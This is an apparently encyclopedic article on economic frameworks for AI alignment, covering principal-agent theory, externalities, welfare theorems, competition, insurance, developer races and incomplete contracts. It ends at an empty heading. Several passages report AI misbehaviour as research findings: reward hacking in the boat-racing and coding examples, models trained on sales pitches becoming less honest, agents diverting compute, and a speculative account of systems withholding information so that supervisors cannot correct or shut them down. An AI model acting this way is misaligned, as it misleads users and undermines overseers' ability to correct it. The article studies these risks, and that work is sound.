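# Economic frameworks for aligning AI with human values beyond market mechanisms

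## In what sense is AI alignment an economic problem?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as people intend. Computer scientists do most of this work, but economists and legal scholars have joined them because their fields have long studied how to get someone to act faithfully on another's behalf, and what to do when a decision that suits one party harms others. Some of these researchers ask how far market mechanisms could keep AI aligned. A market mechanism allocates goods through voluntary exchange at prices, so what gets made depends on what buyers are able and willing to pay for. Other researchers look for arrangements that correct markets, supplement them with other institutions, or replace them for certain purposes.

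### Alignment, rewards and human feedback

Researchers use the word "alignment" in several ways, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some of the definitions are incompatible. A common one requires an AI system's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intended. Scientists cannot yet say what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if they have any, so much research uses a simpler definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Researchers also disagree about what needs aligning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that under one conception, a system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users give it, so making it more aligned amounts to making it more competent.

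Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system tries out actions, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use the reward function to specify what they want, but they can specify it badly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as the reward. The system scored highly by circling around targets that gave points, without finishing the race.

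Unlike points in a game, the helpfulness of an answer has no known formula, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the scores from people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on examples of good answers to questions. They then ask people which answers they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and express them as a single number. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well.

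The score stands in for what people want, and Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective". If developers push the training too far, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits fields such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Even a checkable score can fail to measure what people want. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives the example of a coding system that passes its performance evaluations without delivering the software its owner wanted.

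### The economists' terms

Economists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out and may have other aims or better information. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists familiar pairs, such as employer and employee or shareholder and manager. An employer may be unable to see how carefully an employee works, or to judge the employee's ability before hiring. Even an employer who sees bad work may be unable to prove it in court. If both sides had the same information, the employer could in theory write a contract that made good work the employee's best choice, however much their goals differed. Economists who study delegation therefore pay as much attention to hidden information as to conflicting aims.

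An externality is an effect on someone who did not agree to it and is neither compensated nor charged for it. The standard example is pollution. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that a factory owner weighs the factory's own costs and profits but leaves out the neighbours' medical bills, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to count them. Suppose the last part of its output earns the owner 10 and costs the neighbours 15. If the neighbours paid the owner 12 not to produce it, the owner would gain 2 and the neighbours 3. Helbling notes that such bargains need clear property rights, low transaction costs and no uncertainty or hidden information. When thousands of people live downwind, the bargain rarely happens and the pollution continues.

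Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The factory's extra output is not efficient, because the payment of 12 would make both sides better off. A central theorem of economics states that perfectly competitive markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome if people can trade everything, including effects on third parties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this result "a form of alignment", because private trading maximises a weighted total of everyone's welfare. The weights depend on what each person owned at the start, so the welfare of people who started with little gets little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) observes that the theorem's strict conditions never hold in practice. An efficient outcome can also be extremely unequal.

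### Direct and social alignment

Most definitions of alignment refer to what "we" want without saying who "we" are. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish failures of direct alignment, in which an AI system does not do what its operator wants, from failures of social alignment, in which it does what its operator wants but harms society. For example, Ted builds a system to screen job applicants' résumés and removes race from the training data because he wants the system to be free of racial bias. The data still reflect past bias, and the system learns to use names, addresses and schools as substitutes for race, so its recommendations are biased. This is a failure of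 direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps the users of a social network engaged, as he intended, but also makes them far more politically polarised. He finds out and changes nothing, so this is a failure of social alignment.

Korinek and Balwit also tell a version of the second story in which the polarisation dismays Mark. The software and its effects are the same, but they now class the case as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal and overlooked something else he cared about. Someone who inspected only the software could not tell the two cases apart. Korinek and Balwit also count unfair discrimination among the externalities that AI systems impose, so the applicants Ted's system rejected have a complaint whatever he intended, and the system fails at both direct and social alignment.

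The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Ted would welcome a better way to detect and remove bias, because it would help him get what he wants. Mark has no such motive, and better engineering might only give him a recommender that holds attention more effectively. The public also cannot easily bargain with him, as the neighbours might with the factory owner, because millions of people bear the effects of polarisation and no one can say precisely what each has lost. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to social norms, laws and taxes for cases like Mark's.

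Social alignment requires somebody to weigh the losses an AI system causes against its gains in the way society would choose, so an aligned system may still harm some people. A company whose AI improves may take customers from a rival, and most societies accept that loss because competition benefits consumers. A system that displaces some workers may also be worth having if it creates enough value.

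Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for a single party that creates, runs and controls an AI system, and they acknowledge that dividing the world into an operator and everyone else is a simplification. With a commercial chatbot, one company may train the model, a second may build a product on it, and a customer may use the product. These three can want different things from one another, as well as from the wider public. LaCroix concludes that alignment is always relative to particular principals and a matter of degree, so a system can serve its developer well and the people it affects badly.

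### An analogy, a standard and a causal claim

Researchers who call alignment an economic problem may be making any of three claims. One is an analogy between training an AI system and giving incentives to a worker. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield develop it using the theory of incomplete contracts, which do not specify what should happen in every situation. A designer cannot foresee everything a reward function should score, just as an employer cannot foresee everything a contract should cover. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that cases where AI agents have hidden information and differing goals are "structurally equivalent" to those in which human principals lose out by delegating.

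A worker arrives with her own wants, while a designer chooses what an AI system will pursue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this objection to comparing the two, but reply that once training has begun with a faulty reward function, the system and its designer are still in conflict, because actions that raise the score can reduce what the designer values. Korinek and Balwit go further, arguing that an employer uses incentives because she has little power to change what her workers want, and that a programmer who must work within existing software faces similar limits. Parents and military leaders, by contrast, do try to change the goals of those in their charge.

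These replies justify using the comparison to find where delegation goes wrong, but they do less to show that the same remedies would work for AI. A wage motivates a worker because she can spend it on other things, whereas a reward in training is a score that the training process uses to alter the system. Contract theory results that depend on the worker's savings or her freedom to quit need separate arguments before anyone applies them to AI.

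The second claim is about how to judge success. Korinek and Balwit take their standard from welfare economics, which evaluates outcomes by their effects on everyone concerned. Its main tool is the social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a group based on how each member fares. By this standard, Ted's applicants and Mark's users count whether or not the operator cares about them. Economists cannot determine how much each person should count from individual preferences alone because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress, any coherent social welfare function needs a collective judgement about which values to pursue.

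The remaining, causal claim is that the economy in which developers build AI shapes what they build it to do. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that societies must align their economic system with human values before they can align AI. They attribute the problem to competition, the pursuit of profit and the pressure for speed. Their argument draws on post-growth economics, a group of theories holding that rich economies should pursue wellbeing within ecological limits instead of GDP growth. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar process on a smaller scale. A person's wish for meaningful connection reaches a recommender system as a measure of engagement, the company as a count of daily users, and financial markets as quarterly revenue. They want developers and reformers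 to align AI systems and institutions at the same time.

The recommender example makes the weaker causal claim plausible, because companies choose what to measure and have reason to choose what is profitable. O'Neill and colleagues also make the stronger claim that developing advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth, but their argument does not establish this. In RLHF, people compare answers, and GDP is not part of the reward function. If the economy influences training, it does so through firms' decisions about which products to build, which scores to raise and how much testing to do before release.

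A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. An engineer who wants a system to obey only its operator can borrow from contract theory without adopting a social standard. Someone who finds the comparison with workers misleading can still insist that developers count the harm to third parties. Korinek and Balwit use the welfare standard and propose remedies within the existing economy, while O'Neill and colleagues call for a different economy and would rather satisfy several minimum needs and ecological limits at once than maximise a single total. The claims also have to be judged in different ways. The analogy is useful if it leads to better training methods, while testing the causal claim requires comparing developers who work under different incentives. The choice of standard is an ethical question that experiments will not settle.

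Pinter's model combines a principal-agent problem with an externality. Firms delegate computing capacity to AI agents that can divert part of it to a task their owners never authorised. Diversion also raises the risk of a loss that falls on all firms, and Pinter uses welfare economics to ask whether private investors build too much AI as a result.

### What lies beyond market mechanisms

Markets have never been the only way to allocate things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who described three other ways, which are reciprocity between equals, redistribution by a central authority and production for one's own use. It also notes that companies are typically organized as hierarchies internally. For example, an AI company may buy its chips at market prices, but its managers may decide which projects get them. "Beyond market mechanisms" can therefore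 mean modest changes as well as radical ones.

The most modest approach is to correct the market. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others. The factory owner would owe 15 for output worth 10 to him, so he would stop without any bargaining. Korinek and Balwit suggest taxes on activities such as tracking individuals, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest taxes and caps on the resources AI consumes. Prices still guide decisions in these schemes, but a government must estimate the harm or choose a limit, and the law makes companies comply.

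Other proposals add institutions around the market. Korinek and Balwit recommend impact assessments for AI projects, modelled on those that governments already require for roads and pipelines, and also emphasise informal norms among developers. O'Neill and colleagues want non-profits to own the leading AI companies and would govern AI as a commons, a resource that its users manage under shared rules. One reason to go further than taxes is that people value some things they cannot fully trade, such as the right to fair treatment that Ted's applicants lost. These arrangements rely on more people than a tax does. For example, assessors need access to the systems they examine, and a norm works only if colleagues or customers will penalise those who break it.

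The most radical proposals replace the market for some purposes. O'Neill and colleagues object that markets respond to people's ability to pay, and suggest that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task a human can, might help societies allocate goods by need through universal public services. Citizens would deliberate and vote on options set out by AI tools. Whoever ran such a system would have to find out what people need without relying on what they pay, and get producers to supply it without the prospect of profit.

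## How far would competition and prices align AI on their own?

Any economy has to find out what people want and get producers to supply it. Markets do both through prices. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay comparing capitalism with misaligned AI, gives the example of windshield wipers in the Soviet Union. Planners could estimate how many cars households needed but not how many wiper blades would break, and blades became so scarce that thieves took them from cars. In a market economy, when bad weather breaks more blades, the price rises and manufacturers make more without knowing which drivers need them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that such knowledge is scattered across the population and that prices bring it together. People who trust markets to align AI expect prices to bring together knowledge about which AI systems serve people well.

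### The case for markets

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that "no company or person wants a reward hacking agent", meaning one that scores well without doing what its owner wanted, as the boat-racing system did. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He expects people to have personal AI agents, systems that plan and act for them with little supervision. If users can switch providers very easily, they will soon notice and abandon agents that serve somebody else. Developers then have a commercial reason to align their systems, at least with their customers.

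Insurance extends the argument to failures that buyers cannot judge in advance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has reason to investigate and to charge careful customers less. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to fire insurers who encouraged brick building in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, and car insurers who developed crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. They see a similar process beginning in AI. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises. Smaller vendors bought insurance to match them, and had to adopt the safeguards their insurers required. Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company that develops standards and risk models for AI insurance, and Trout consults for it, so all three have a stake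 in the argument. They acknowledge that insurers still lack good risk models for the most advanced systems.

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, add auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence, and argue that uncertainty about risk already discourages companies from adopting AI. They value an AI investment as E − λσ, where E is the expected return, σ measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. Suppose an erratic system has an expected return of 10 and a σ of 8, while a dependable one has an expected return of 8 and a σ of 2. If λ is 0.5, the erratic system is worth 6 and the dependable one 7. If enthusiasm for AI lowers λ to 0.1, the erratic system is worth 9.2 and the dependable one 7.8. The formula also includes only the investor's own return, so harm to others counts only if the investor has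 to pay for it. The paper does not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

Krier has a more ambitious answer to the problem of harm to others. He thinks AI agents could lower the cost of private bargaining over pollution, an idea associated with the economist Ronald Coase, enough for it to work among thousands of people. If a child has asthma, the parent's agent would set a high fee for diesel trucks to enter the street, and a delivery company's agent would compare that fee with the cost of another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition to bargain with a factory. The scheme still needs a political decision about who initially holds which rights, and courts to enforce payment. Krier concedes that prices can't deal with catastrophic risks such as an engineered pandemic, and he leaves those to the state.

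### Competition between misaligned systems

A more formal argument for competition does not require any developer to be well aligned. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults AI systems made by rival drug companies. Each system favours good treatment but also its maker's drugs. Every sale one company wins is lost by another, so averaging the companies' aims cancels the biases and leaves the doctor's own aim. More generally, the argument requires the user's utility (a number for how good each outcome is for her) to be close to a weighted sum of the providers' utilities, with no negative weights.

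In one version of the model, each company commits to a way of answering, and the doctor tries all the systems and picks the best. If that system is worse for her than a perfectly aligned one, switching to the aligned system would raise her utility. Because her utility is a weighted sum of the companies' utilities, the switch would also benefit at least one company, which could offer the aligned system and win her business. The market therefore settles only when the doctor does about as well as she would with an aligned system.

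Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable weighted sums exist. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, first under its original instructions and then under 100 rewordings of them. The best weighted combination of the reworded versions came closer to the original ratings than any single version did, with about half the error. With real people's film ratings as the target, a combination cut the error by more than 70 percent. These tests support the condition when biases point in different directions, but the condition fails if all providers share a bias. If they all profit from keeping users engaged longer, no weighting removes that aim. The theoretical model also assumes that the user judges each system correctly, and it gives no separate weight to anyone else her decisions affect.

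The original model has a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different goals. If providers can tailor a system to each user, a similar condition guarantees every user nearly the result that an aligned system would give using only the information all providers share. If each provider must offer everyone the same system, as with models that anyone can download, the guarantee can fail completely. A provider may withhold information to prevent some users from acting in ways it dislikes, and the market can reach an equilibrium in which no user learns anything useful.

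### What the welfare theorems promise

Under the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, ideal markets are Pareto efficient. The theorem assumes complete markets, in which people can trade even future goods and effects on third parties. It also assumes perfect competition, in which trading is frictionless, everyone has the same information and nobody can influence prices. Finally, it assumes that people always want a little more of something.

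*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) builds on the standard proof. Suppose another feasible allocation made Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's new bundle of goods must cost more than her budget, since otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have spent the difference on something better. So the new allocation costs more in total at market prices. But competing producers already make the most valuable output possible at those prices, so the economy cannot produce the new allocation. The argument fails if prices leave out something people care about, because the cheaper bundle may then be the better one.

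Under the second theorem, competitive markets can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if a government first redistributes what people own, using transfers that do not depend on how they behave. Besides complete and competitive markets, the theorem requires convexity, which roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that producing more does not make each unit cheaper. AI fits the production condition poorly because a model is expensive to train but cheap to serve to each additional customer.

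Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield read market efficiency as a form of alignment in which initial ownership sets how much each person's welfare counts. Suppose Ana owns nine tenths of everything and Ben owns the rest, they have the same tastes, and a 1 percent rise in consumption adds the same amount to either person's welfare. After trading, Ana still has nine tenths of each good. A planner who counted Ana's welfare nine times as heavily as Ben's would choose the same division. According to the second welfare theorem, society can choose different weights by changing who owns what at the start. An AI developer who follows market demand adopts whatever weights the existing distribution of ownership implies.

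### Assumptions that AI strains

Markets handle third-party harm worst when it is widespread, delayed and disputed. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, starts with a noisy bakery, whose neighbours can bargain with the owner. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, a government can step in, and if the pollution is global, governments have to cooperate. If the damage also comes years later, politicians have little reason to act in time. The essay treats the risk of human extinction from AI as the hardest case, because people also disagree about whether the danger exists. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that safety testing of ordinary products avoids much of this problem, because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might injure.

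When buyers cannot judge quality, the market protects even them less well. If customers cannot tell a well-tested system from an untested one, both sell at the same price, and the developer who paid for testing earns less. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches for electronics, asked simulated customers who could not check the claims to choose between pairs of pitches, and trained the models on the winners. Under one of their two training methods, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent for one model and from 0.9 to 1.3 percent for the other, despite instructions to be truthful. In a similar test with social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for one model but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for the other.

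Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and the model with the larger proportional rise in misleading pitches won hardly any more customers. El and Zou showed pitches from the other model to people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons. The simulated customers never used the products or read reviews, so the experiment omits reputation, which is a large part of the case for relying on markets. The experiment still suggests that training a system to win customers can make it less honest where customers cannot check its claims.

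Market power is another difficulty. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that firms using AI agents may keep growing, because the agents produce data that improve later agents and a firm can copy each improvement across its whole operation. They add that a large firm does not necessarily have market power, and that a firm with market power does not necessarily harm consumers. Even separate firms may stop competing on price. In experiments, pricing algorithms that learn independently have settled on prices above the competitive level without an agreement between their owners, and researchers have found evidence of this in Germany's petrol market.

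The theorems also take people's wants as given, but some products shape the wants they satisfy. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* describes how Purdue Pharma sold the opioid OxyContin by playing down the risk of addiction. Doctors prescribed it, pharmacies supplied it and consultants planned its marketing, each with their own reason to sell something patients would pay for. Patients' willingness to pay was a poor guide to their welfare because the drug itself made them willing to pay more. A recommender system or chatbot that changes what its users want creates the same problem, and we can't tell from its sales figures whether the change was good for them.

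### Markets populated by AI agents

Hadfield and Koh also consider AI agents that buy and sell. An agent that compares every offer with almost no effort removes friction, which brings the economy closer to the conditions of the first theorem. But nobody can specify all their preferences to an agent, just as no employer can write a complete contract, so it will sometimes buy the wrong things. These mistakes hurt the person it shops for and can also stop prices from reflecting what people want. Prices stay accurate if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But copies of a single model are likely to make the same mistakes, so millions of purchases could push prices in the same direction.

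Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme, theoretical case of hidden quality, in which the economists Ely and Szentes model machines that can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish normal machines from "mutants" that multiply faster, the mutants take over, and the economy eventually produces only more machines and nothing for people.

Markets also depend on legal institutions that were designed for people and companies. A seller can sue a buyer because the law identifies both, and lenders can check a borrower's credit record. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration. The law could make a registered person liable for everything an agent does, but courts seldom hold people liable for acts they could not foresee, and an owner who tells an agent to make a million dollars may foresee little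 of what it will do. Alternatively, agents could become legal persons with assets that a court can seize. Either change would have to come from legislatures and courts rather than from the market.

Perrier examines how such agents affect the theorems. His version of the first theorem lists seven conditions that together guarantee efficiency. Some are familiar, such as the requirement that nobody can influence prices, but others are new. Before trading begins, society must settle whether any AI systems count as having welfare of their own. Prices or rules must cover important rights, attempts to manipulate what people want, and the quality and origin of what is for sale. An agent must also choose as its principal would, or some charge must correct the difference.

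Perrier also bounds how much welfare a principal can lose through a shopping agent's errors. Suppose the agent's score for any affordable basket differs from the principal's true welfare by at most 3. At worst, the agent overrates a poor basket by 3 and underrates the best one by 3, so the basket it buys is at most 6 worse than the best. Aligning the agent better therefore reduces the largest possible loss. If one of the seven conditions fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

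In a companion paper with the same main title, Perrier (2026) finds more serious problems for the second theorem. The standard proof of this theorem requires the seven conditions, though another kind of proof might not. Transfers work only if money can make up for whatever people lack. Someone may value a right, such as control over an AI system that acts in her name, so highly that no quantity of goods would compensate her for losing it. A government then has to protect the right directly. The planned prices also no longer lead to the intended outcome if a persuasive system changes what people want after the government makes its transfers but before people trade. Perrier adds a more speculative problem, that an AI system's choices may fit different preferences in different contexts, with no single set behind them. If such a system's welfare counted, somebody would have to decide which of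 its preferences to respect.

### A race between two developers

Competition can cause harm even without manipulation or hidden information. Suppose two developers each choose between testing a new system carefully and releasing it fast. A developer that releases fast wins customers from a careful rival, but fast releases harm outsiders.

| Choices | Payoffs to developers | Harm to outsiders | Total |
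|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 and 3 | 0 | 6 |
| One fast, one careful | 4 (fast) and 1 (careful) | 2 | 3 |
| Both fast | 2 and 2 | 5 | −1 |

If its rival is careful, a developer gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If its rival is fast, it gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. Each developer gets 1 more by being fast in either case, so both choose to be fast and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both were careful. Compared with both being careful, the developers lose 2 in total and outsiders lose 5, so the combined payoff falls from 6 to −1.

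*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that this logic holds even if everyone involved sees the danger, since a company that slows down loses its lead and an employee who resigns is replaced. It suggests allowing AI companies to agree to slow down, as a form of collusion in the public interest. Each developer would still gain 1 by breaking the agreement, but reputation can enforce it if the race has many rounds. If each developer stays careful until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round, breaking the agreement gains 1 now but loses 1 in each later round. It therefore brings no net gain if the developers expect at least one more round on average. This threat doesn't deter a developer who believes that the first advanced system will decide the race, because that developer expects no later rounds.

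A defender of markets could reply that the table leaves out penalties for haste, such as higher insurance premiums, a missing safety certificate or lost customers. Any such penalty above 1 changes the result. With a penalty of 1.5, a fast developer gets 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while a careful developer still gets 3 and 1. Both therefore choose care, and the total returns to 6. The penalty has to depend on conduct, so an insurer that charges careful and fast developers the same premium does not change the result. The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only one faces it, that developer is careful, the other stays fast and the total is 3.

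Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so premiums depend on liability law. If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, a developer would owe 2 if it alone rushed and 2.5 if both did, enough to make both careful. If courts recovered only a third of that, premiums would be about 0.7 and 0.8, and developers would still gain by rushing. Insurers also need data on past losses, which CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes as missing. Many insurers are responding by excluding AI from their policies. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers have largely not priced the risks from AI agents that their existing policies cover.

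A safety standard can show when developers have rushed, but they need a reason to meet it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) relies on insurers, investors and large customers to provide part of that reason, and treats legal mandates as a hedge in case market forces prove too weak. Customers have most reason to punish haste when it could hurt them. Trout and colleagues give the example of developers' promises to protect customers from copyright claims. Writers and artists take no part in the sale of an AI tool, but copyright law may let them sue the companies that use it, so those companies valued protection and developers competed to provide it. People affected by a polarising recommender system usually have no such legal claim, and its advertisers have little reason to ask for a safer system.

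## What does the theory of incomplete contracts say about training an AI?

Penalties can give a developer reason to be careful, but the developer still has to turn what it wants into a reward function. Employers face a similar difficulty when they write contracts. A complete contingent contract would set the worker's pay for every action in every situation, but real contracts have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side would expect a delivery if a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten.

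### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair the reasons people leave gaps in contracts with reasons designers misspecify rewards. People cannot foresee everything, and writing down even what they can foresee takes time and money. A term is also of little use if a court cannot check whether someone has broken it. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a judge decide then. Someone may also keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would give away valuable information.

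| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of everything that might happen | The designer cannot think of everything, so the system has harmful side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly |
| Nobody can describe some conditions precisely or prove them in court | Nobody yet knows how to train a system on some goals |
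| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap |
| A party gains by leaving a gap | The designer withholds information from the system, or the system acts to preserve its reward |

The last pairing is the loosest, because designers do not bargain with machines over rewards. Revising a reward also differs from renegotiating a contract because a worker has to agree to new terms, while a developer can retrain a system without its agreement, unless it is capable enough to resist. Until it is retrained, a released system acts on the flawed reward, so the developer has to weigh the harm it might do against the benefit of learning from its use.

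Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A designer should therefore look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

### Ownership

Economists treat ownership as the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If a lease doesn't mention who may use a bakery's oven at night, the oven's owner decides. A main result in the field is that ownership should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most to the value both sides produce together.

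Sometimes this means selling the whole business to the agent. Suppose a shop earns 100 if its manager works hard and 60 if she does not, and she would need 20 to compensate her for the extra effort. On a fixed wage, she has no financial reason to work hard. Once she buys the shop for 70, she comes out 10 ahead if she works hard, after accounting for her effort, and loses 10 if she does not. The seller gets 70, which is more than the 60 the shop would have earned without her hard work. This works only if the manager can afford the price and does not mind the risk.

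An AI system cannot own a business, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving it incentives like an owner's by rewarding it for the results of the whole activity as well as for its own narrow task. In their example, the designers of software that tags photographs on a social network could also reward it for the network's size, advertising revenue, employee retention, and the absence of bad publicity. Google's software once tagged Black people as gorillas, which offended users and probably hurt several of these measures.

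However, these all measure what the company gains. Mark's polarising recommender would do well on them as long as polarisation cost his company nothing. Ownership in this sense can improve direct alignment, but it improves social alignment only where harm to outsiders eventually costs the company.

### Measured and unmeasured work

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives. Most jobs combine several tasks, and a reward for one draws effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. A garage that pays mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

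Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the value to the principal is the product of the hours spent on each. If the principal pays only for measured work, the agent spends all 10 hours on it, and the value is 10 × 0 = 0. If the principal offers flat pay and the agent splits the time evenly, the value is 5 × 5 = 25.

The example makes a strong assumption about motives. The agent does whatever pays most under the first scheme, but under the second works 10 hours for no extra pay and divides them as the principal would wish. This makes sense for someone who doesn't mind working that long, likes both tasks equally and is happy to help when it requires no sacrifice. In a Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) describes service to a principal as privately costly "at least beyond some base level", which allows for such a person. If the agent disliked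 all work, flat pay would also yield 0.

A weak reward can be better than none. Suppose a small bonus for measured work persuades the agent to work 12 hours, with 7 on the measured task and 5 on the other. The value rises to 35. If a large bonus leads the agent to work 14 hours, with 13 on the measured task and 1 on the other, the value falls to 13.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for speed may overwhelm any weak reward for courtesy. Flat pay has no exact equivalent, because a system learns nothing from a reward that never varies. The closest substitute is to rely on what the system has already learned, for example from demonstrations of good driving, and to limit how much later training optimizes for speed.

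*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models this problem formally. An AI system divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its output. Each quality has a value w to the principal and, if the evaluation covers it, a reward r. The system has partly absorbed the principal's aims, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than those aims, drives its behaviour. The system acts as if a quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w when the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)w when it does not.

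For example, suppose a system divides 10 hours between two qualities, one evaluated and one not. Each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it, and w and r both equal 1. If λ is 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the system spends 8 hours on the evaluated quality. The two qualities add up to 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an even split. If λ is 0.9, the system spends 9.9 hours on the evaluated quality and the total falls to 3.46. A gap in the evaluation therefore does less harm when the system has absorbed more of the principal's aims.

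Wang and Huang expect the gaps to grow as developers give AI agents more tools, because evaluators have to check both each tool and how the tools work together. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so there are up to 55 things to check. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, which raises the total to as many as 210. If evaluators can run only five checks per tool, their coverage drops from 91 percent with ten tools to 48 percent with twenty.

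In Wang and Huang's model, the principal's goal is a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities, so a reward equal to that sum would cause no distortion. Their claim that a single score for the final result captures only one dimension of quality is therefore too strong. The difficulty is building a score that responds to each quality as the principal would. Wang and Huang leave experimental tests of their predictions to future work.

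### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. If a manager knows too little to question her assistant's recommendations, the assistant has real authority even though the manager has formal authority.

In their model, a principal's knowledge can also discourage an agent. Suppose an assistant can do research that costs him 3 and produces a project worth 10 to him if it goes ahead. A well-informed manager would overrule him eight times out of ten, so he expects only 2 from the research and doesn't do it. A manager too busy to study the matter would overrule him two times out of ten, so he expects 8 and does the research. The manager may gain by staying uninformed, because her ignorance makes it believable that she will rarely interfere.

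Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the model to AI systems that might act strategically to avoid correction or shutdown, though they call this part of their work speculative. Such a system might consider what its supervisors know and how often they have intervened before, and then withhold the information they need to decide whether to switch it off.

The advice that supervisors stay uninformed does not apply well to AI. The human assistant avoids research because it takes effort, but a developer can try to train an AI system to do research no matter how often people overrule it. Keeping supervisors uninformed would also defeat the purpose of having them.

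Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a more promising suggestion, that a system's willingness to ask for human input might indicate good alignment. Human correction lowers the reward of a badly aligned system, by its own reward function, more than that of a well aligned one. But a strategic system could ask often about matters on which it already agrees with people and never about the rest, so evaluators would have to look at what it asks about as well as how often.

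### The box and the vase

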